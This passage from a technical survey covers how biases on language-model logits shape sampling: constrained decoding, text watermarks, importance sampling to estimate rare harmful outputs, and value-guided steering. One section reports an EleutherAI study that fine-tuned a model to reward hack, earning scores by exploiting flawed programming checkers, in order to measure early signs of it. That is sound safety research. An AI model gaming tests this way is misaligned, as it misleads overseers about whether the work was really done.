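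Reddy and colleagues measure each masked step's KL divergence from the base model, which is log(1/Z), where the normaliser Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Forcing an opening brace that had a probability of 1% gives a divergence of 4.6 nats, but if every valid text begins with that brace, the step creates no gap between masking and p*. In a format with fixed wording around a single answer, masked samples and exact samples from p* are nearly the same, and both have to give the answer before any working.

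Their remedy instead changes the context by having the model write a draft without constraints, then write the formatted answer with the draft in view. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model from 15.2% to 39.0%. Average accuracy across six models and four benchmarks rose from 32.9% to 43.5%. Some of the gain surely comes from letting the model work through the problem in writing, which also helps when no format is required.

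A mask can also enforce the wrong rules. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) examined a TypeScript checker that accepts only part of the language. In one case, the model was about to call a function that it had not yet defined. The mask blocked the call, and the model used an existing function instead. Constrained programs were less likely under the model's own distribution, and fewer of them worked. A perfect sampler would not solve this, because the checker excludes valid programs.

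The reverse can also happen when the required format determines the solution. Ahmed and colleagues report perfect accuracy on Sudoku puzzles with their resampling method. But a Sudoku has only one valid solution, so any method that guarantees a valid grid gets the right answer, and their accuracy is not evidence that the method samples faithfully.

### Watermarks: a moderate bias at every step

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets its owner recognise text from a particular model. Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced a scheme in 2023 that uses a secret key and the previous token to split the vocabulary pseudo-randomly into a green list and a red list. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026) describes how the sampler adds a fixed bias to every green token and a detector with the key counts the green tokens in a text.

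If the green tokens have half of the probability at each step, a bias of +2 raises their share to 88% by the odds rule. Text written without the watermark would contain about 50 green tokens in 100, with a standard deviation of 5, so a text with 88 is more than seven standard deviations above that average.

The effect on a whole text is large. Each step adds 0.33 to the KL divergence from the base model, which comes to 33 over 100 tokens. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, estimating the base model's behavior by reweighting such texts would take nearly 10¹⁹ samples. Readers may notice little difference, because the bias mostly swaps one plausible word for another.

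*MC²Mark* (2026) measured the loss in quality at two strengths of bias. The green-list scheme in its comparison, MPAC, also hides a message in the text by changing the lists from one position to the next. ROUGE-1, like BLEU, measures word overlap with a reference text.

| Watermark | Summaries, ROUGE-1 | Summaries, perplexity | Translation, BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.377 | 6.42 | 20.2 |
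| Green list, bias of 1.0 | 0.372 | 6.79 | 20.0 |
| Green list, bias of 1.5 | 0.368 | 7.42 | 19.0 |
| BiMark, no fixed bias | 0.385 | 5.08 | 20.3 |
| MC²Mark, no fixed bias | 0.378 | 6.37 | 20.7 |

A bias of 1.0 barely worsens these measures. At 1.5, translations score more than one BLEU point lower and the perplexity of the summaries is 16% higher.

*DMark* (2025) tested stronger biases on diffusion language models, which fill in tokens in any order instead of from left to right. A bias of 1 kept perplexity below 4.5 but was too weak for reliable detection. With a bias of 2, perplexity stayed below 6.5, and on one collection of web text the detector caught 96.6% of watermarked texts when a quarter of the vocabulary was green and 60.6% when three quarters were. A bias of 5 or more made detection nearly perfect but pushed perplexity above 20 in one setting. *DMark* recommends a bias of 2 with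 half the vocabulary green.

### Why predictable text reacts differently

Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is. It is high where many words would fit and low where one token is nearly certain, as in the middle of a name or a line of code. Suppose one token has a probability of 99%, and the remaining 1% is split evenly between green and red tokens. If the likely token is red, a bias of +2 on green tokens raises the chance of sampling a different token from 1% to 4.1%. If the likely token is green, that chance falls to 0.6%. The average of the two cases is 2.3%, up from 1% without the bias.

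At such a step the watermark leaves hardly any trace, since the model usually writes the same token whichever list it is on. The KL divergence is also small, at 0.04 when the likely token is red. But choosing a different token here may misspell a name or break a program, while in open-ended prose it usually just means another word. A stronger bias makes this much more frequent. At +5, when the token the model was 99% sure of is red, the model would choose a different one 43% of the time.

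*TextSeal* (2026) describes two schemes that reduce the damage. SWEET leaves low-entropy steps unmarked, and MorphMark adjusts the size of the bias according to how much probability the green tokens already have. Both still distort the distribution wherever they add a bias.

### What "distortion-free" watermarks preserve

Other schemes mark the text without adding a bias. They use the key, instead of a random draw, to choose each token. In the Gumbel-max scheme, the key and the recent text yield a pseudo-random number u between 0 and 1 for each candidate token. The sampler picks the token with the largest value of u^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. Averaged over all possible keys, each token is chosen with probability exactly p. A detector with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the chosen tokens had unusually high values of u.

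*TextSeal* calls a scheme "distortion-free" if each token keeps its original probability on average over the random seed. A green list does not meet this definition. In the example with a 99% token, that token's average probability over both lists is 97.7%, so the bias lowers the likely token's probability on average, whatever the key. *TextSeal* found that Gumbel-max and SynthID, another distortion-free scheme, gave the best balance between quality and detection.

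The guarantee holds for one token at a time, averaged over keys, but an operator may use the same key for many texts. With one key and one context, Gumbel-max always picks the same token. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, a thousand samples from the same context will all give the same token. A user who reads a single answer is unaffected, but someone who samples repeatedly to estimate the model's probabilities, or to collect varied answers, will get badly distorted results unless the seed changes each time. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* therefore classes distortion-free schemes of this kind as changing the probabilities at every step once the key is fixed.

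Predictable text limits these schemes as well. If one token is certain, the scheme selects it under every key, so that token can't carry a watermark. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* proves that the number of tokens needed to recover a hidden message grows with the ratio of the message's length to the entropy per token.

In the *MC²Mark* comparison, both schemes without a fixed bias matched or slightly exceeded the unmarked model on word overlap. BiMark's perplexity was 5.08, against 6.42 for the unmarked model, so its texts were noticeably more predictable than the model's own. This is hard to explain, because a scheme that left the distribution of whole texts unchanged should have had about the same perplexity as the unmarked model, not a lower one. Word overlap alone would not have revealed the difference.

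## How well does a biased model measure rare behaviour?

Reweighted samples are most useful for measuring behaviour that is too rare to count directly. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* notes that, at that volume, a fault that occurs once in a million answers would come up thousands of times a day. By Owen's rule, estimating a fault's rate by ordinary sampling with a relative standard error of 10% takes about a million outputs if the fault occurs once in 10,000, and about 100 billion if it occurs once in a billion.

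Small tests miss most of these failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports tests of five open models on 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times at a temperature of 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A second model judged the answers, and even rare mistakes by this judge could inflate the second figure. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even if the tested model never gave a harmful one. No sampling method can reliably measure a probability below the judge's false positive rate.

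### Event scarcity and uneven weights

Yang and colleagues (the group that uses the term "under-coverage", not the Guided-RLVR group) avoid this problem with events that a program can check exactly. In most of these events, a single token, such as "soDeliveryDate", appears in the first 10, 30 or 50 tokens of a text. Others require three particular tokens, or a score above a threshold on a simple profanity classifier. They list 319 combinations of event, text length and model, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). The rarest events have a probability of about one in a billion.

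Yang and colleagues sampled about a million ordinary texts to find the true probability of a token. In each text, they added up the probability that the model gave the token at each step until its first appearance, rather than counting how often it appeared. Every text contributes to this sum, even if the token never appears. For a token with a probability of four in a billion, the standard error was 0.74%, so roughly 5,600 ordinary texts would have been enough for a standard error of 10%. This method needs no biased model, so it is the better choice for anyone who only wants to know how often a token appears. The paper uses single tokens, because their true probabilities are known, as a stand-in for events that can't be measured this way.

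They split the variance of an importance sampling estimate into two parts. If the proposal produces the event with probability r, the variance from N texts, divided by the square of the true probability, is

[ (1 − r) / r + D / r ] / N.

The first term, event scarcity, is large when the proposal rarely produces the event. In the second term, D measures how uneven the importance weights are among texts that contain the event, and equals their variance divided by the square of their mean. When a bias multiplies the odds of the rare token in the earlier example by 100, the first term is about 9.5 and the second about 0.5. At a factor of 1,000 they are 0.6 and 1.1, and at 10,000 they are practically 0 and 1,400. Both terms are zero for the perfect proposal, which is the base model conditioned on the event.

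### Biasing logits, activations or weights

Yang and colleagues compare three ways to build a proposal. The first is a logit bias, with one number for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. The second adds a fixed vector to the activations, the internal numbers that each layer passes to the next. The third uses LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

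Their training method, Iterative Unalignment, can tune any of the three. In each of 300 rounds, it samples 128 texts from the current proposal and adjusts the proposal to increase a score minus a penalty. For single tokens, the score is the average log-probability of the target token over all steps, which can guide training even at the start, when the token almost never appears. The penalty is the KL divergence from the base model at each step. Its strength rises when the effective sample size is below a target and falls when it is above. After training, the method draws fresh texts from the final proposal and weights them as usual.

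The table shows the results with changed weights for GPT-2 tokens whose probabilities are between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. The times include training.

| Text length | Texts needed, ordinary sampling | Texts needed, changed weights | Time, ordinary sampling | Time, changed weights | Gain in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 tokens | 87 million | 349 | 4.7 days | 4 minutes | 1,750 times |
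| 30 tokens | 77 million | 255 | 12 days | 11 minutes | 1,660 times |
| 50 tokens | 92 million | 1,103 | 25 days | 37 minutes | 949 times |

This accuracy standard is loose, requiring only that 95% of estimates fall within a factor of ten of the true value. Ordinary sampling roughly meets it when it has a 95% chance of producing the event at least once, which takes about 3 divided by the event's probability in samples. The gain stayed above 800 times at the stricter standards that Yang and colleagues plot, down to a factor of about three.

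Training a proposal saves computation only when the event is rare. For three tokens that had to appear in a fixed order, the whole procedure took about 60 times as much computation as ordinary sampling when the event had a probability of 0.26%. The two methods took equal amounts at a probability somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in 33,000, and at about one in 800,000 the procedure took 35 times less. The saving was smaller, up to 11 times, for events that needed three tokens in any order, because the proposal had to cover every possible order.

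### How logit biases performed

Logit biases tuned by Iterative Unalignment worked, but not as well as changing the weights. On 10-token texts, changing the weights took fewer samples for single tokens at every accuracy level shown, on both models. On 50-token texts, the logit bias also lost more of its advantage as the required accuracy rose. For profane text from Gemma-2, the bias became less efficient than ordinary sampling at the stricter accuracy levels.

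Yang and colleagues also tried cross-entropy search, which needs no gradients. It draws 128 random bias vectors, generates one text with each, ranks the texts by the same score, and moves towards the average of the vectors that produced the top 30%. On 10-token texts, this greatly reduced the sampling needed at some levels of accuracy. On 50-token texts, it gave no measurable gain for the tokens in the table's range, and for profanity it needed more samples than ordinary sampling. An older version of the search, which reweights its samples to match the base model, never produced the token "ActionCode" in 98,304 training texts of 30 tokens.

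Length may matter so much because the search adds noise to the bias of every token, including the tens of thousands that have nothing to do with the event. Each round averages about 38 random vectors, so some noise remains, and no penalty pulls the unrelated tokens' biases back. With the settings Yang and colleagues used, they would drift by about 0.8 in 100 rounds, unless the search stopped earlier. Random biases of that size add 0.32 per token to the KL divergence, or 3.2 over 10 tokens and 16 over 50. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, correcting for them takes about 25 samples for 10 tokens and nearly 9 million for 50. Iterative Unalignment raises the target's logit directly, and its penalty holds the other biases close to zero.

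But a fixed bias is the same in every context, and no search can remove that limit. Suppose a model starts one text in 1,000 with A and the rest with B. The token X follows A half the time, but B only once in a million. X then appears in about 0.05% of texts, almost always after A. A bias that multiplies the odds of X by a million makes X appear in about half of all texts, but still only one text in 1,000 starts with A. A second bias on A would help in this toy case, but in real text many openings can lead to a rare token, and the words in them are also common elsewhere. Changing the model's weights can make a word more likely in one context without doing so in every context.

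### Confident underestimates

In the same toy model, an estimate can be badly wrong even though its standard error looks small. A sample of 200 texts from the biased model has an 82% chance of containing no A. When it has none, about 100 of the texts contain X, always after B and each with a weight of 0.000002. The estimate is then one in a million, with an apparent standard error of 7%, but the true probability is 500 times higher.

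The effective sample size of the texts with X does not reveal the problem. It is as high as it can be, because these texts all have the same weight. The weights of all 200 texts also average close to 1, as they should. Capping the weights would not help either, because a text with A followed by X has a weight of only 0.5, even though this is 250,000 times the weight of the sampled texts with X.

Yang and colleagues therefore use effective sample size only to adjust the strength of the penalty, not as proof of a good estimate. The penalty cannot restore ways of producing the event that the training score leaves out. A score that is too narrow, and so misses some of these ways, can make the estimate far too low. This does more harm than a score that is too broad, which wastes samples on texts without the event.

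Mean squared error, the usual measure of accuracy, can also hide the failure. An estimate of zero has a relative squared error of 1, while an estimate ten times too high has a relative squared error of 81. Yang and colleagues found that, by this measure, the token with the worst estimates appeared to have improved the most, because its estimates were nearly all too low. They instead measure error in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too low counts as much as one ten times too high.

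### Missed paths in a reward-hacking study

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran into this problem while looking for early signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The tests used programming problems with deliberately flawed checkers. EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on examples of cheating so that it would gradually learn to cheat, and saved copies during training.

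The proposal was a second copy of the model, trained on cheating solutions that contained no reasoning. It generated only the opening words of the reasoning, and the model under study generated the rest, so the importance weight depended only on the opening. EleutherAI compared the weighted estimates with rates counted mostly from 64 ordinary attempts per problem.

| Saved copy | Weighted estimate of cheating rate | Counted rate | Error |
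| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 | about 100,000 times too low |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 | 90,000 times too low |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 5.5 times too low |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 4 times too high |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 1.8 times too high |

The last two estimates are above 1, so they cannot be valid probabilities. The early estimates were usually based on one to ten successful exploits with very uneven weights. In this case the uneven weights were some warning of error, but they could not be used to determine its size.

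The cause was the same as in the toy model. The proposal began with reasoning about how to cheat, but early in training the model mostly reasoned innocently and then wrote code that happened to exploit the flaw. Of the 56 exploits found by counting at copy 15, 62.5% had no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning. By copy 44, only 17% of exploits lacked such words, and the estimates were much closer to the counted rates.

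Longer openings raised the cheating rate but were much less likely under the model. At the first copy, going from 5-word to 45-word openings raised the cheating rate from 4.1% to 13.1% and lowered the openings' average log-probability from −15.8 to −86.9.

The trend in the estimates was more informative than their size. The trend over the first few copies ranked all six cases in which an exploit later became common above all ten in which it did not. But eight of those ten came from models never trained on cheating, so the test mostly separated very different kinds of training. It provides little evidence about whether the method could warn of cheating within a single reinforcement learning run.

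### Mixing with the base model and switching back

*Estimating Tail Risks* keeps its proposal closer to the base model. It samples answers from a version of the model with shifted activations, then weights the harmful ones as usual. Three settings control the proposal: the strength of the shift, the share α of the base model's probabilities that the sampler mixes in at every token, and the point at which the shift ends and the base model writes the rest of the answer.

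Mixing at every token limits the weights less tightly than a defensive mixture of whole texts, which keeps every weight at or below 1/α. With token-by-token mixing, each token's factor can be as high as 1/α, and the factors multiply. With equal shares (α = 1/2), the limit for a 100-token text is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Switching back to the original model after ten tokens lowers the limit to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, because every later token has a factor of exactly 1. Switching early works well when the first few words decide whether an answer will be harmful, as they often do when the alternative is a refusal.

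The method chooses the three settings by first generating trial answers with random combinations of them and weighting the harmful answers to represent the base model. It then picks the combination under which these weighted answers would be most likely. This estimates the proposal closest, in KL divergence, to the base model conditioned on a harmful answer. The method used a tenth of the requests to choose a single proposal for all of them.

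Estimates from this proposal matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000. The comparison cannot confirm estimates for much rarer behaviour, because it leaves out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer. For one request to the model Phi-4, the method estimated the probability of a harmful answer at 5 × 10⁻¹², which no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could check.

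Even an accurate estimate applies only to one wording. When another model rephrased that request without trying to provoke a harmful answer, the highest estimate among 25 versions was 0.15%, about 300 million times the estimate for the original wording. Measuring the risk in actual use therefore requires estimates for many wordings. In a test with 7,725 rephrased requests, the estimates for 30% of them predicted the highest risk among the other 70% well. That test may overstate how well the method works, because a random split puts versions of the same request in both groups.

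### Markov chains

Other methods avoid building a biased model. Dorman and colleagues sample from globally tilted distributions, in which a score for the whole text replaces the total bias. Their Markov chain keeps the current text up to a random point and has the base model write a new ending, as do some of the chains that correct masked samples. The chain accepts the new text if the tilt favours it. Otherwise, the chance of acceptance falls exponentially with the loss in score. The base model's probabilities cancel in this rule, so the method needs only the texts and can run through an interface that does not return log-probabilities, provided that the model can continue a given opening.

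A test of the method used a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, and measured how often it produces text that is very hard to read. With about 400 million generated tokens, the chains could estimate probabilities several orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could with the same number of tokens. The chains also revealed a failure that the training data would not have suggested. Some of the least readable stories repeated a syllable such as "ru" dozens of times, and the model gave these texts a fairly high probability. The estimates for the rarest texts are rough, since doubling the length of the chains changed some of them by nearly 100%.

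Yang and colleagues tested this Markov chain method on five single tokens, giving it 1.38 times the computation of their own method, Iterative Unalignment. Its estimates were good for a token with a probability of 0.06% and usable for one with a probability of about one in 90,000. It never produced the other three, whose probabilities were about one in 560,000 or lower. Iterative Unalignment produced each of the five tokens in at least 17% of its texts, and its estimates were all within a factor of two. The comparison may be unfair to the Markov chains, however. They raised the frequency of the most common token only from 0.06% to 0.10%, which suggests that their tilts, fixed in advance for all tokens, were too weak.

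### Weighted ensembles

Like sequential Monte Carlo, the method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling* generates many texts in parallel. It uses only the base model. At intervals, it groups unfinished texts that seem about equally likely to produce the event and gives each group the same number of places. Suppose 2 of 100 equally weighted texts look promising. The method copies them until they fill 50 places and fills the other 50 with a random selection of the remaining 98 texts. Each group keeps its share of the total weight, so each promising copy has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004 and each of the other texts has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196. The final estimate is the total weight of the finished texts that contain the event.

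This estimate is unbiased however the method forms the groups, but poor groups make it inefficient. With random groups, 91% of runs completely missed a toxic-story event with a probability of about one in 80,000. The best version grouped texts by the model's activations early on, when the words showed little sign of toxicity, and later by a toxicity score. It was 2.2 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, judged by the variance between runs. By the same calculation, the activation-shifting method of *Estimating Tail Risks* was 0.6 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, far below the 10 to 20 times reported for it elsewhere. The models and events were different, and the lower figure comes from a comparison run by a competing group.

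The gain from weighted ensembles is much smaller than the one Yang and colleagues achieved on single tokens, and there is little evidence for it. For two kinds of harmful answer, which Llama 3.1 8B gave 2.6% and 3.8% of the time, the results of 1,024-sample runs varied about as much as those of ordinary sampling would. For a third kind, which it gave 0.25% of the time, they varied less than half as much, but there were only five runs.

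Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when the definition of the event changes after sampling. In one test, the threshold for a toxic story was lowered from 5 to 3, which raised the event's probability from 0.0044% to 0.029%. The old samples from the activation-shifting method gave an estimate 58% too low, because its proposal had concentrated on the most toxic stories. Those from the weighted ensembles gave estimates within 2% of the new probability when the groups used activations early on, and 14% too high when they used only the toxicity score. A logit bias tuned to one event has the same weakness as the shifted activations. It can still produce the newly included texts, but perhaps too rarely for weighting to correct the estimate.

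## What bias would produce the outputs one wants?

Estimating the rate of a rare event requires a bias that makes the event common. Most users have broader goals, such as more correct answers or shorter ones, which they can express as a reward for each finished text. The ideal bias for a given reward has an exact formula. A fixed bias for each vocabulary token can match that formula only in special cases, so many steering methods use biases that change with the text so far.

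### The best distribution for a reward

Maximising the reward alone would make the model write whichever text scores highest, however unnatural. The usual goal therefore subtracts the KL penalty from reinforcement learning, with its constant written as τ instead of β:

average reward under q − τ × KL(q‖p).

To find the best q, define

p*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y) / τ) / Z*,

where r(y) is the reward of text y and Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the goal turns it into

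τ × log Z* − τ × KL(q‖p*).

Only the KL divergence depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p* and positive otherwise. The best distribution is therefore p*, the globally tilted distribution with r(y)/τ in place of the total bias.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, a right answer earns a reward of 1, and τ is 0.72, so exp(1/τ) is about 4. Then p* multiplies the odds of the right answer by 4 and is right 80% of the time. After the penalty, it scores 0.66. A model that always answered correctly would score 0.5, the same as the base model, because the penalty would cancel its entire gain in reward.

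### The ideal bias at each step

To sample from p* one token at a time, the sampler needs its next-token probabilities. For a token k after a text s, they are

p*(k | s) = p(k | s) × V(s, k) / (the sum of the same product over all tokens).

V(s, k), the soft value of the reward, is the average of exp(r/τ) over the base model's continuations of s followed by k. Multiplying a token's probability by V(s, k) is the same as adding log V(s, k) to its logit, so log V(s, k) is the ideal bias. The formula for a plain bias had a separate factor for the bias on k, but there is none here because the reward applies to the finished text and V(s, k) already includes the whole reward.

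If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the soft value depends only on the chance of success:

V(s, k) = 1 + (exp(1/τ) − 1) × (probability of a right answer after s and k).

Suppose that at the start of a solution, "Let" leads to a right answer 60% of the time and "Since" 20% of the time. With exp(1/τ) = 4, their soft values are 2.8 and 1.6, so the ideal bias favours "Let" by log(2.8/1.6) = 0.56. In another problem, "Since" may be the better opening. Once the model has made a mistake from which it never recovers, both words have a soft value of 1, so neither should get a bias.

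### When one fixed list is enough

Cohen and colleagues work out when a fixed list of biases, one number δ(k) for each token, gives exactly p*. The condition is that

log V(s, k) = δ(k) + c(s)

for every prompt, every text so far and every token. The number c(s) can change from step to step because it is the same for all tokens and cancels in softmax. The differences between tokens have to stay the same everywhere.

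*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that meets this condition. A model writes n random binary digits, the reward r is the share of 1s, and τ is 1/n. Each 1 then adds 1 to r/τ, regardless of its position or the other digits. The ideal bias is therefore a fixed +1 on the digit 1, which raises its probability from 50% to 73% at every step.

The yes-or-no model no longer meets the condition once it has to answer many questions. If "yes" is right for half of them, the ideal bias on "yes" is +1.39 for those and −1.39 for the rest. Any fixed bias on "yes" raises accuracy on one half by as much as it lowers it on the other, so overall accuracy stays at 50%. A fixed list of biases can therefore adjust a habit that is good or bad in nearly every context, but it can't supply the right answer to each question.

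Since the condition rarely holds exactly, Cohen and colleagues also prove a bound for lists that come close. For rewards between 0 and R and texts of T tokens,

gain in average reward ≥ (v / R) × (1 − exp(−R/τ)) − R × ε × √(T/8).

Here v is the variance of the reward among the base model's answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The error ε is the largest distance between the fixed list and the ideal biases at any step p* can reach. This distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences over the whole vocabulary, after subtracting from every difference the constant that makes the distance smallest.

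The term with v is the minimum gain from p*. It is zero when all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward. The term with ε is the loss from using a fixed list. It doubles when texts become four times as long, but the term with v doesn't change.

The bound is too loose to guarantee a gain in practice. With a reward of 0 or 1, v is at most 0.25, and at 1,024 tokens √(T/8) is 11.3. The guarantee then holds only if ε is below 0.022, and ε would exceed that if a single token's ideal bias varied by 0.05 between contexts. The bound also doesn't cover the reward that Cohen and colleagues use for accuracy, which is 0 for a right answer and minus infinity for a wrong one. With that reward, p* is the base model conditioned on answering correctly, and τ has no effect.

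### Using importance sampling to find the bias

To estimate the list, Cohen and colleagues ask what reward would follow on average if someone inserted token k at a random position and let the base model write the rest. Trying this for every token would take far too many samples. Their method reuses ordinary samples from the base model instead. It picks N positions at random from them and computes

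estimate for k = (1/N) × the sum of exp(r/τ) / p(k | s) over the positions where the model wrote k.

Dividing by p(k | s) applies an importance weight, which makes the estimate exactly right on average. The token is certain to appear in the imagined experiment but had probability p(k | s) of appearing in the sample, so a token that had a 10% chance counts ten times.

For example, suppose a model continues a solution with "So" 10% of the time and "Maybe" 90% of the time. In 100 samples, "So" appears 10 times and leads to 6 right answers, while "Maybe" appears 90 times and leads to 27. If each right answer counts as 1 and each wrong one as 0, the estimates are (6 / 0.1) / 100 = 0.6 for "So" and (27 / 0.9) / 100 = 0.3 for "Maybe". The bias for "So" relative to "Maybe" should be the logarithm of their ratio, ln(0.6 / 0.3) ≈ 0.69.

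Estimates for rare tokens can be much too high or too low. One appearance of a token with a probability of 0.0001 counts as 10,000 appearances, while a token that never appears gets an estimate of zero, whose logarithm is negative infinity and would ban the token. Cohen and colleagues therefore add a small constant (0.052 for MATH, a set of competition problems) to every estimate before taking the logarithm. They then subtract the mean so that the biases average zero.

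The estimates are also usually too low for tokens that fit only a few contexts. Suppose a token has a probability of 50% at one position in a hundred and almost none at the others. If it would help equally at every position, 99% of its true value comes from positions where a real sample will almost never include it, so the estimate is about 100 times too low. The learned bias therefore depends partly on how many positions suit a token, not only on how much the token helps.

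For MATH, Cohen and colleagues drew 64 solutions per problem and used 128 positions from each. Trying another τ then takes a single matrix multiplication and no new samples. The method needs no access to the model's weights, but it needs the base probability of each sampled token and permission to set biases, a combination that providers of hosted models have restricted. The experiments all used open models.

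### What the learned biases achieved

With Llama 3.1 8B, the learned biases raised accuracy on the 5,000 MATH test problems from 30.3% to 33.1%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so the gain is probably real. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but that is only three more correct answers on a 45-question test. The gain on GSM8K's school mathematics problems was small. When Cohen and colleagues grouped the vocabulary into 32 clusters with one bias each, the results stayed close to the base model's, so the gains depend on biasing tokens individually. Using reinforcement learning to train about 10 million extra weights with LoRA worked better than the biases, reaching 31.1% on GPQA.

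Another set of experiments rewarded short outputs. The reward was the logarithm of 1,024 divided by the output's length. Cohen and colleagues kept only settings that preserved accuracy on separate validation problems. The table gives the average output length in tokens on MATH.

| Model | Base model | Learned bias | Weight training with LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 316 | 299 | 6 |
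| Llama 3.1 8B | 941 | 864 | 466 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,018 | 1,018 | 276 |

The bias shortened Llama's outputs by 8%, while weight training halved their length. The generation limit was 1,024 tokens, so nearly all of Qwen's outputs must have reached it with or without the bias. A bias on the end marker does little if the marker's probability is tiny at every step. Cohen and colleagues also used greedy decoding in these tests, so a bias had an effect only where it changed the most probable token.

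The list for accuracy made only 137 tokens more likely and 5,602 less likely, measured by the average change in each token's log-probability at the points where the biased model wrote that token. The largest average increase was 1.66, which makes a token about five times as likely. It was shared by two strings that end the output, the end marker and " Problem", which the test program treats as the start of a new exercise. Words such as "Answer", "Since" and "Compute" and the digits 1, 2 and 3 also became more likely. So did "Keywords", "User" and the number 453, which are probably accidents of the data.

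The tokens that lost the most probability included "Question", "Examples", "Explanation" and "Lesson", which tend to open new sections or exercises. "Moreover", "Therefore" and names such as "Alice" also lost probability. Cohen and colleagues interpret this as the bias generally discouraging the model from drifting away from the problem. But the lowest number in the list is only −0.00025, so the bias barely lowers any logit directly. These tokens must have lost probability because others gained it at the same step. "Question" and "Lesson" probably compete with " Problem" at the end of a solution, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from the model stopping at the right place.

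The list for short outputs makes finer distinctions, favouring a single line break over a double one, "Use" over "Using", and inline formulas over formulas on their own line. It also makes "Check" less likely, which saves tokens but may remove useful verification.

### Experts and anti-experts

A bias that depends on the text so far can come closer to log V(s, k). One way to get such a bias is to compare two other models. DExperts, a method from 2021, trains an expert on texts with the desired quality and an anti-expert on texts without it. At each step it adds

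α × (expert's logit for k − anti-expert's logit for k),

where α sets the strength. If the expert gives "thanks" a logit 2 higher than the anti-expert does, and α is 1.5, "thanks" gets a bias of +3 at that step. It may get none a few words later.

This difference is exactly the ideal bias when the expert is the p* for some reward and the anti-expert is its base model. By the formula for p*, the log-ratio of their probabilities for k is then log V(s, k) minus a number that is the same for every token. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) points out that this identity requires a model that is the optimum for the reward, which an arbitrary scoring model need not be. An expert and an anti-expert trained on separate collections of text generally do not meet this condition for the reward a user has in mind.

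Scaling the log-ratio by the strength α adds another error. Doubling it at every step (α = 2) does not give the p* for a doubled reward, because the average of a square differs from the square of an average. The two distributions agree only at the last token, where there are no later tokens to average over.

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) uses the same ratio between a model trained on human preferences and the model it was trained from. It scores each token by this ratio alone, regardless of how likely the token was to begin with. The paper argues that this pursues the reward more directly than following the trained model's own probabilities.

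### Classifiers and value models

Another approach trains a model to predict how a partial text will turn out. FUDGE, which Kevin Yang and Dan Klein introduced in 2021, uses a classifier that estimates the probability that the finished text will have a desired attribute, such as a formal tone. The bias is

log P(attribute | s followed by k).

For a goal that a text either meets or misses, this is exactly log V(s, k) if the classifier is accurate on the base model's continuations. SHIM, which predicts whether a text will satisfy a grammar, has the same form.

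*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes two related methods. The Plug and Play Language Model combines a pre-trained model with one or more simple classifiers, and Reward-Augmented Decoding changes token probabilities with a reward model that processes text from left to right. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) re-ranks the candidate tokens using the estimated value of each possible continuation.

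When the reward can take many values, there are two ways to turn predictions into a bias. Earlier value-guided methods used the expected reward:

(average of r after s and k) / τ.

The ideal bias instead takes the logarithm of an average:

log (average of exp(r/τ) after s and k).

*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2025) proves that guiding by the expected reward does not in general lead to p*. For example, suppose one token always leads to a reward of 0.5, while another leads to 1 or 0 with equal probability. Both have an expected reward of 0.5, so at τ = 0.1 each gets a bias of 5. The ideal biases are 5 for the first token and 9.3 for the second. The second is higher because the biases at later steps can steer the text towards the reward of 1.

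Zhou and colleagues train a separate model to predict the distribution of rewards, from which the sampler can compute the ideal bias for any τ. For right-or-wrong tasks, this model only has to predict the probability of success. To collect training data, they have the current guided model write the beginning of a text, have the base model finish it from a random point, and record the reward. They use the guided model for the beginnings because it writes some that the base model rarely would, and the predictions have to be accurate for those too.

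The value model can be much smaller than the model it guides. Zhou and colleagues used a one-billion-parameter model to guide a 70-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, their method had higher accuracy and a smaller KL divergence from the base model than two methods based on the expected reward.

They also tested Q♯ on a puzzle that requires looking ahead. In a star-shaped graph with d paths leading out from the centre, the model has to write the path to a given end point. Models trained on next-token prediction learn to pick the first step at random and follow that path to its end, so they are right once in d attempts. The model solved nearly all the puzzles when guided by learned values. Two reinforcement learning methods that changed the model's weights did no better than one in d. But one of the methods based on the expected reward did about as well as Q♯, so this test shows that looking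 ahead helps but doesn't show that the soft value is better than the expected reward.

### Small errors in the value

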